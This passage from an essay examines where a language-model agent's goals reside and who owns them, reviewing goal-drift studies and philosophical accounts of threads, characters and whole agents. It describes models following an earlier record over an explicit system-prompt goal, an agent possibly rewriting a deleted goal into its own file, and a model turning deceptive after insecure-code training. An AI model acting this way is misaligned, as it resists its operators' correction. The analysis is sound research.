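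Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model did both more often after inheriting the larger one's history. Replacing the history with summaries weakened these effects. A single line about street names shows even less of how the old model worked than a summary does, so a new model might keep the project but carry it out in its own way.

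### Taking over from a model that had drifted

Research on *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given, tests goals more directly. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied drift in a simulated investment fund and attributed it mainly to the model continuing patterns in its context. Filling the context with one repeated token caused less drift than keeping the user's messages and replacing the agent's replies with random sentences. Length alone is therefore an unlikely cause, but the result supports the pattern explanation only indirectly, because random sentences don't show an agent pursuing the wrong goal.

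Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same fund to test whether drift passes from one model to another. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed it to cut emissions. They measured drift as

$$GD = 0.5 - 0.5 \left( \frac{S - M}{T} \right)$$

where *S* is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, *M* the money in stocks that work against it and *T* the total budget. If the agent invests everything, this is simply the share of its money in the wrong stocks.

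GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal over 30 steps, while the newer models showed almost no drift. The newer models then continued one of GPT-4o-mini's drifted runs for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

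The system prompt still contained the right goal, so some models followed the record of another model's actions over an explicit instruction. A record of the model's own actions could have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its system prompt to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the reasoning version of Sonnet and the GPT and Gemini models mostly did.

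The drift scores may exaggerate how far the new model inherited the goal itself. It takes over a portfolio as well as a record, and in a longer test most models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. GPT-5-mini also drifted more when the prompt didn't make clear that existing holdings counted towards the budget. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients by insurance status, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under similar pressure. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may drift less.

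The takeover from GPT-4o-mini also changed two things at once, since the record came from another model and showed that model pursuing the wrong goal. To separate the two effects, the newer models would also have to continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had kept pursuing the right goal.

### A crossed design

To separate the model's effect on the goal from the notes' effect, researchers would need to test every combination of two models and two sets of notes. Suppose model A, left without a task, writes notes about cataloguing street names, and model B writes notes about counting storm drains. Each model then runs many times from a fresh copy of each set of notes, in the same scaffold and with the same folder of town records. A judge who doesn't know which model is running labels each step as work on street names, storm drains or neither.

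The results in this table are invented. The first number in each cell is the percentage of steps serving street names, and the second is the percentage serving storm drains.

| What decides the goal | A with street-names notes | A with storm-drains notes | B with street-names notes | B with storm-drains notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The notes | 90 / 5 | 5 / 90 | 90 / 5 | 5 / 90 |
| The model | 90 / 5 | 90 / 5 | 5 / 90 | 5 / 90 |
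| An interaction | 90 / 5 | 5 / 90 | 5 / 90 | 5 / 90 |

In the interaction row, A works on whatever its notes describe, while B counts storm drains regardless of its notes. For the share of steps spent on street names, Choi and colleagues' formula gives (5 − 90)/(5 − 90) = 1 when A reads B's notes and (5 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 0 when B reads A's. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference between the models.

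The outer columns are identical in all three rows, so watching each model work from its own notes can't show whether the notes or the model determines the goal, however long the model keeps to its project. That requires the swapped combinations, in which a model works from another model's notes.

Several details could make the results misleading. If the scaffold doesn't load the notes and B never opens them, it will look as though B followed its own inclinations over the notes. A and B may also write in different styles, so researchers should repeat the test with "street names" and "storm drains" swapped in otherwise identical notes. Runs without notes would show what each model tends to do anyway. Because one early choice can shape a whole run, ten runs of 100 steps should count as ten observations, not a thousand.

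Existing studies cover many of these combinations, but they don't fully cover self-set goals. Goyal and Ray tested all four combinations for facts, and Choi and colleagues did so for habits. Ganz and colleagues also tested all four, but with the same assigned task in each. Menon and colleagues tested old and new models on their own records and new models on an old model's record, but they didn't give GPT-4o-mini a record from a model that had stayed on track. Szeider tested models on their own records for projects that agents chose themselves, but he only asked for ratings in the swapped combinations.

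His set-up could fill the missing cells if the new model kept working after the swap. For example, the o3 agent last planned to fix the four bugs in its ant simulation. If Opus were given that history and ten more cycles, it might fix the bugs, or it might drop the simulation and return to the Ship of Theseus.

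## Whose goal is it?

If Opus fixed the four bugs in o3's ant simulation, it would be finishing a project that another model started. The project might then belong to Opus, to o3 or to something larger, depending on what kind of thing can have a goal.

The street-names line has at least six possible owners:

- the *weights*, which made this project likelier than others;
- a *running instance*, meaning the model at work on one set of chips or in one conversation;
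- the *thread*, the continuing series of exchanges in which the line appeared;
- a *character*, the person-like figure that the model's outputs present, such as an assistant with a taste for local history;
- the *whole agent*, made up of model, scaffold and notes;
- the *person who wrote the prompt*.

The weights and the chips are the easiest to doubt as owners of the goal. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the usual objections. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, and the same weights behave so differently in different conversations that no single set of desires fits all the behavior. One conversation may run on chips in New York, then Texas, then California, and one chip may process many conversations at once. If the street-names goal belonged to a chip, that chip would also have the goals of dozens of strangers' agents. The objections to the weights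 are stronger for particular projects than for broad tendencies such as helpfulness, which training builds in.

### Threads and quasi-desires

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that chatbot users are talking to a "quasi-agent" tied to the memory of one conversation. A system has a *quasi-desire* for something if an observer can interpret its behaviour as showing a desire for it. Interpretationists define desire itself this way, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-desires are real desires. In passages quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he says quasi-desires are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-desires to cover the flat. By this standard, something in the street-names agent clearly has a quasi-desire for the catalogue, but it is unclear what that something is.

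Chalmers wants an owner that really processes the inputs and outputs, lasts through the conversation, has coherent apparent beliefs and desires, has the ones it appears to have, and forms a single system. He thinks a thread meets these requirements best. One running instance succeeds another if it receives the other's whole conversational history as its context. In the notation used for agents, a thread is a series of instances

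$$I_1, I_2, \dots, I_n \quad \text{where } I_{t+1} \text{ receives } h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The instances can run on different chips or even use different models. Chalmers compares threads to the characters in *Severance*, a television series in which people have separate memories at work and at home. He is sympathetic to the view that memory and other psychological links, more than a continuing body, make someone the same person over time.

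This definition suits a chat better than a coding agent. Compaction removes most of a coding agent's history, and a new session may start with only AGENTS.md. On a strict reading, the thread and its quasi-desires end at each compaction. A looser reading could count a summary or a file as enough of a link, but then ten agents that loaded the same AGENTS.md at once would all continue the thread of the agent that wrote it.

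Congdon objects that quasi-desires are too easy to overturn. If a user tells the model to act as a villain, or as a Python interpreter that outputs only code, its apparent values change at once, even though the thread continues. He thinks such states are more accurately described as predictions that depend on the context. He also imagines two models taking turns to produce single tokens. He expects the result to be coherent, and concludes that a thread could exist only at the level of the single token.

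The alternating models are not much of a problem for Chalmers, whose definition already allows a thread to pass between models. The sudden reversals matter more, but they don't always happen. Menon and colleagues found that some models kept pursuing profit after the system prompt gave them a different goal. And a person who abruptly drops a project is still the same person. So the objection shows that a thread can easily lose its goals, but the thread could still have had them.

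### When the model changes within a thread

Beckmann and Butlin argue that changing the model introduces a new mind. They prefer one of the candidates Chalmers discusses, the *virtual instance*, which is one model's processing of one conversation, regardless of which chips run it.

Their reason is the amount of information that passes between tokens inside a model. To predict what follows token 101, Llama 3 70B can draw on cached values from 100 earlier positions, through 8 sets of links in each of 80 layers. That makes

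$$8 \times 80 \times 100 = 64{,}000$$

links, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles a plan. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", researchers found a representation of "rabbit" before the model had output the first word of the line, and this representation influenced the words that led up to the rhyme.

These values work only with the weights that computed them, so a second model has to process the text again. If it took over partway through the line, it might rhyme with "habit" instead. When the same model moves to another server, it usually has to process the text again too, but it computes almost identical values. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a virtual instance can survive a change of server, but that a change of model replaces its mental states, if it has any, all at once.

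The "rabbit" plan doesn't contradict the finding that models fail to hold on to secret choices, because the model would form much the same plan again from the same text.

On this view, if the street-names agent switched to another model overnight, the goal's owner would cease to exist and a new owner would start with a written copy of the goal. How much that matters depends on the theory of desire. A representationalist has reason to care that the internal states are new, but an interpretationist has less reason to care as long as the agent keeps searching for maps in the same way.

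### Characters in the conversation

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the mind is entirely outside the model. In their view, a character emerges between the user and the model as each predicts the other, and it exists in their shared conversation.

The argument starts with two friends, Roberta and Callum, playing Dungeons & Dragons. Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen well by attributing desires to her, such as a wish for order at court. But the queen doesn't need a mind of her own, because Roberta's beliefs about the queen and her own wish to keep the game going explain everything the queen does. They also explain the moments when Roberta steps out of the role. An account with only Roberta's and Callum's minds therefore works better than one that adds minds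 for the queen and the bard.

Keeling and Street think a chatbot differs because nobody is in Roberta's position. They see no good evidence that the underlying model has a coherent psychology of its own, and several models, or several copies of one, may produce a single character's lines. The user isn't simply imagining the character either, as the castaway Chuck does with his volleyball, Wilson, in the film *Cast Away*. Two people predicting whether a chatbot will refuse a request can find out who was right, but nothing could correct their guesses about Wilson's behaviour. On Keeling and Street's interpretationist view, the character really has desires if attributing them to it gives the most efficient predictions.

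Such a character could outlast a change of model. Keeling and Street compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men take on in turn. They expect continuity to fail only if the new model can't portray the character faithfully. Faithful portrayal is hard in practice, because a new model may carry out an inherited project with different habits.

Evidence from inside models gives some support to the view that goals belong to the characters a model plays, but it also ties those characters more closely to the model. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's internal states that tracks how much it favours a task. For the usual assistant character, the value along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model played an "evil" character, the value for phishing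 became high. The preference seems to depend on the character, since the same weights can produce both.

In a preliminary experiment, Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. They shifted the cached values for the model's earlier replies towards those of the usual assistant, without changing the text. They asked the model who it was ten times with each set of values. It always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original values and a language model with the altered ones. The character depended on the model's internal states as well as the text the user could read. Beckmann and Butlin consider characters and virtual instances equally serious candidates for minds, and don't choose between them.

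The street-names agent is an awkward case for the character view. Keeling and Street require a conversation between a model and a user, or between two models, and this agent had only a shell and a folder. No one was modelling the agent, which may have had no one to model either. They also accept that some characters, such as a pirate produced by the prompt "You are a pirate", are too thin to need a psychological explanation. An agent that has output one plan and a few search commands may be equally thin, although forty steps of consistent work would give an observer more to explain.

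### Doubts about a stable identity

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that language-model agents have the stable identity that all this discussion assumes. They list four conditions that anything must meet before people can treat it as an ordinary agent:

- *identifiability*: an observer can tell the agent apart from its surroundings;
- *continuity*: it remains the same agent during a run;
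- *persistence*: it remains the same agent from one run to another, and small disturbances don't transform it;
- *consistency*: its actions and descriptions don't contradict one another.

They argue that four features of language models undermine these conditions. The models are stateless, their outputs are partly random, small changes in wording can alter what they do, and they interact with the world only through text. Adding a history to the context helps, but any persistence then depends on whoever selects, shortens or edits that history.

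The last point applies to goals. If the survival of the street-names line depends on a scaffold's summary, then the scaffold's developer is partly responsible for the agent keeping the goal. This counts against the view that the model owns the goal, but less clearly against the view that the whole agent does, because the agent includes the scaffold and people's memories also depend on processes they don't control.

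Perrier and Bennett want developers to measure these properties before, during and after deployment. For the street-names goal, developers could restart the agent many times from slightly reworded notes. An agent could reliably resume the catalogue and still be inconsistent in other ways, like the agents that kept working on their programming tasks after compaction but lost the rules that came with them.

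### Is the model the agent's puppeteer?

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, assigns goals to the whole agent, which persists and pursues them, and describes the model as a stateless engine without goals. Ordinary automation carries out a policy a developer wrote in advance, whereas an agent produces its own course of action once it has a goal. Foster offers this as a way of organising software, which leaves open whether the agent wants anything or whether some other mind is responsible for all the apparent wanting.

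A marionette could behave exactly like someone with beliefs and desires, yet nobody thinks it has any. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that this is because the explanation for each of its movements involves the puppeteer's mental states about that movement. They propose that anything whose behaviour always has this kind of explanation lacks beliefs and desires of its own.

They use the requirement to exclude two other cases. A novelist might give her characters detailed beliefs and desires, then work out at each stage what they would do. Her beliefs about their actions explain everything they do, so the characters have no minds. Likewise, when Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and the explanation of the lawsuit depends on that lawyer's beliefs about what Microsoft is doing.

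Much like the novelist, the model in Smallville worked out what Isabella would do next. If the model had beliefs about what she would do, she was a character it controlled, and the party was never her goal. The same could be true of the street-names agent.

One could avoid this conclusion by denying that the model has a mind, as Keeling and Street do. But a puppeteer might need only beliefs, not stable desires, and the "rabbit" plan represented part of the output the model was about to produce.

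Another way is to say that the model is part of the agent, just as a person's cortex is part of the person rather than an outside controller. But the lawyer is part of Microsoft too. The difference must be that the lawyer also has a separate life, with wishes unrelated to the company. A model is somewhere in between. The same weights run thousands of other agents, but there is little sign that they pursue a separate goal of their own while running this one. If that is right, the model is more like the cortex than the lawyer.

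The requirement is also open to doubt. If a choreographer has planned every step a dancer takes, the explanation for each step includes the choreographer's intentions about it, yet the dancer still believes that a turn comes next and wants to do it well. One could amend the requirement to exclude only things whose behaviour doesn't depend on any mental states of their own. But applying it would then require knowing whether an agent has mental states, which the requirement was meant to help decide.

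An operator who writes the prompt "catalogue the town's old street names" has no beliefs about the agent's fortieth search for maps, so the operator's mental states can't explain that search the way a puppeteer's explain a marionette's movements. An operator who dictated every command would be much closer to a puppeteer.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle raised a similar problem about parts and wholes in 1980. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but has a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man uses the rules to match one set of shapes to another, and passes back answers that Chinese speakers find sensible. The man understands none of it, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

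According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The whole-agent view resembles the systems reply to Searle's Chinese room argument. On this view, the model, the scaffold and notes.txt together have the street-names goal, though none of them has it alone. The counterpart of Searle's man memorising the rulebook would be training the model until it pursued street names without notes. A defender of the whole-agent view would say this moves the goal's basis from a file into the weights. Someone who agreed with Searle could say there was no real goal in either case.

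Searle's example is persuasive in large part because the man already has a mind and can report that he doesn't understand the questions. If a model has no separate mind, nobody inside the agent could report a lack of interest in street names. The example is also about understanding, whereas on the dispositional theories a goal requires only the right tendencies to act, which a whole system can have even if none of its parts does.

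### Three histories of the same line

The candidates are easier to compare if we keep the wording of the goal fixed and vary where it came from. Suppose first that the operator wrote "catalogue the town's old street names" in the system prompt. The operator wants the catalogue and the agent pursues it on the operator's behalf, so both can have the goal, as an employer and an employee can. Goldstein and Lederman, whose account Beckmann and Butlin discuss, describe a chatbot's desires in roughly this way, as a lasting wish to be helpful, honest and harmless, along with whatever goals the prompt supplies. In this case, the agent's wish to help comes from its weights, while the specific goal of cataloguing street names comes from the prompt.

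If the agent wrote the line without being given a task, no person wants the catalogue, so the goal can't plausibly be the prompt author's. It could still belong to the thread, the character or the whole agent. There is still little reason to attribute it to the weights, unless the model would choose street names in most of its runs.

The hardest version is the one with a hint. Suppose the system prompt sets no task but mentions that the town archive has some wonderful old maps, and the agent then decides on the catalogue. Researchers could measure the influence of the hint as

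$$\Delta = P(g \mid \theta, h_{\text{hint}}) - P(g \mid \theta, h)$$

where *g* is the agent's choice of street names and *h* is the same context without the hint. If 60 of 100 runs chose street names with the hint and 3 of 100 without it, Δ would be 0.57. (These numbers are invented.) The hint would then account for most of the choices, though that wouldn't make the goal the operator's. Many people have taken up a hobby because of a friend's remark, and the hobby is still theirs.

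The agent's context and behavior are the same whether the operator dropped the hint on purpose or by accident. If the goal is the agent's own when the hint was accidental, it is hard to see how the operator's intention could make it any less so. That intention matters much more for deciding who is to blame if the project goes wrong.

### What would remove the goal

Each answer implies something different about how to get rid of the goal.

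| If the goal belongs to | What should remove it | What it should survive |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Retraining the model | Edited files and new threads |
| A virtual instance | Ending the conversation or changing the model | A move to another server |
| The thread | Ending the thread | A change of model, or an edited file while the context still contains the line |
| A character | Replacing the character with another | A new model that can portray the same character |
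| The whole agent | Deleting every copy that the scaffold or model could find, or installing a model that ignores them | The loss of one copy, if another restores it |
| The prompt's author | Changing the author's mind | Anything done to the agent |

A user can test these answers by deleting the goal and seeing whether it comes back. Stopping the agent isn't enough, because the work would stop whichever answer was right. If the user ended the session, removed the line stating the goal from every file and started the agent a hundred times, a goal in the weights would reappear in many of the runs. If it reappeared in only three, the weights would contain only a slight inclination towards it, and retraining the model would be a poor way to remove it.

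Retraining could also change much more than one project. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then also gave hostile and deceptive answers to unrelated questions. This suggests that narrow training can alter a model's whole character, though the experiment added a bad behaviour, and training away a harmless project might have different effects.

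Editing the file is easier, but if the user deletes the line from AGENTS.md while it is still in the agent's context, the agent may keep following it and write it back. The user would do better to end the session first, then check the file, the summaries and any memories that a background process has extracted.

### Who answers for a written goal

Beckmann and Butlin mention responsibility as one reason to ask where an AI system's mind is. People hold individuals responsible for their own actions, and may want to do the same with AI. But something can be held responsible without having goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deny that Microsoft has desires, yet courts can hold it liable. Perrier and Bennett point out that stable institutions such as the law give companies their identity. A legal system could hold someone responsible for an agent's conduct without first deciding whether the agent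 wants anything.

Suppose the street-names agent sends so many requests to the archive's website that the site goes down. If the operator set the goal, the operator is responsible for it, and perhaps for failing to limit how the agent pursued it. If the agent set the goal, no person chose it, but the operator still chose to leave an agent running with internet access and no task. The scaffold's developer may share the blame if the software loaded the agent's own note as a user's instruction. The model's developer may also share it if the model tends to ignore websites' limits. In the version with the hint, an operator who mentioned the maps to get the catalogue without asking for it is responsible in much the same way as one who asked.

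Holding the thread or the character responsible would do little for the archive. Neither has money to pay for repairs, and ending the thread would stop the requests without compensating anyone. Keeling and Street leave open whether characters might one day have legal rights and responsibilities. Until characters have them, the archive has to bring its claim against a person or a company.

To decide which one, the archive would need to know where the line in AGENTS.md came from, and the line itself doesn't show who wrote it. A log of each change to the file, with the model's context at the time, would show whether the operator or the model wrote the line and whether a possible hint came before it. The log couldn't show whether the operator meant the remark about the maps as a hint.
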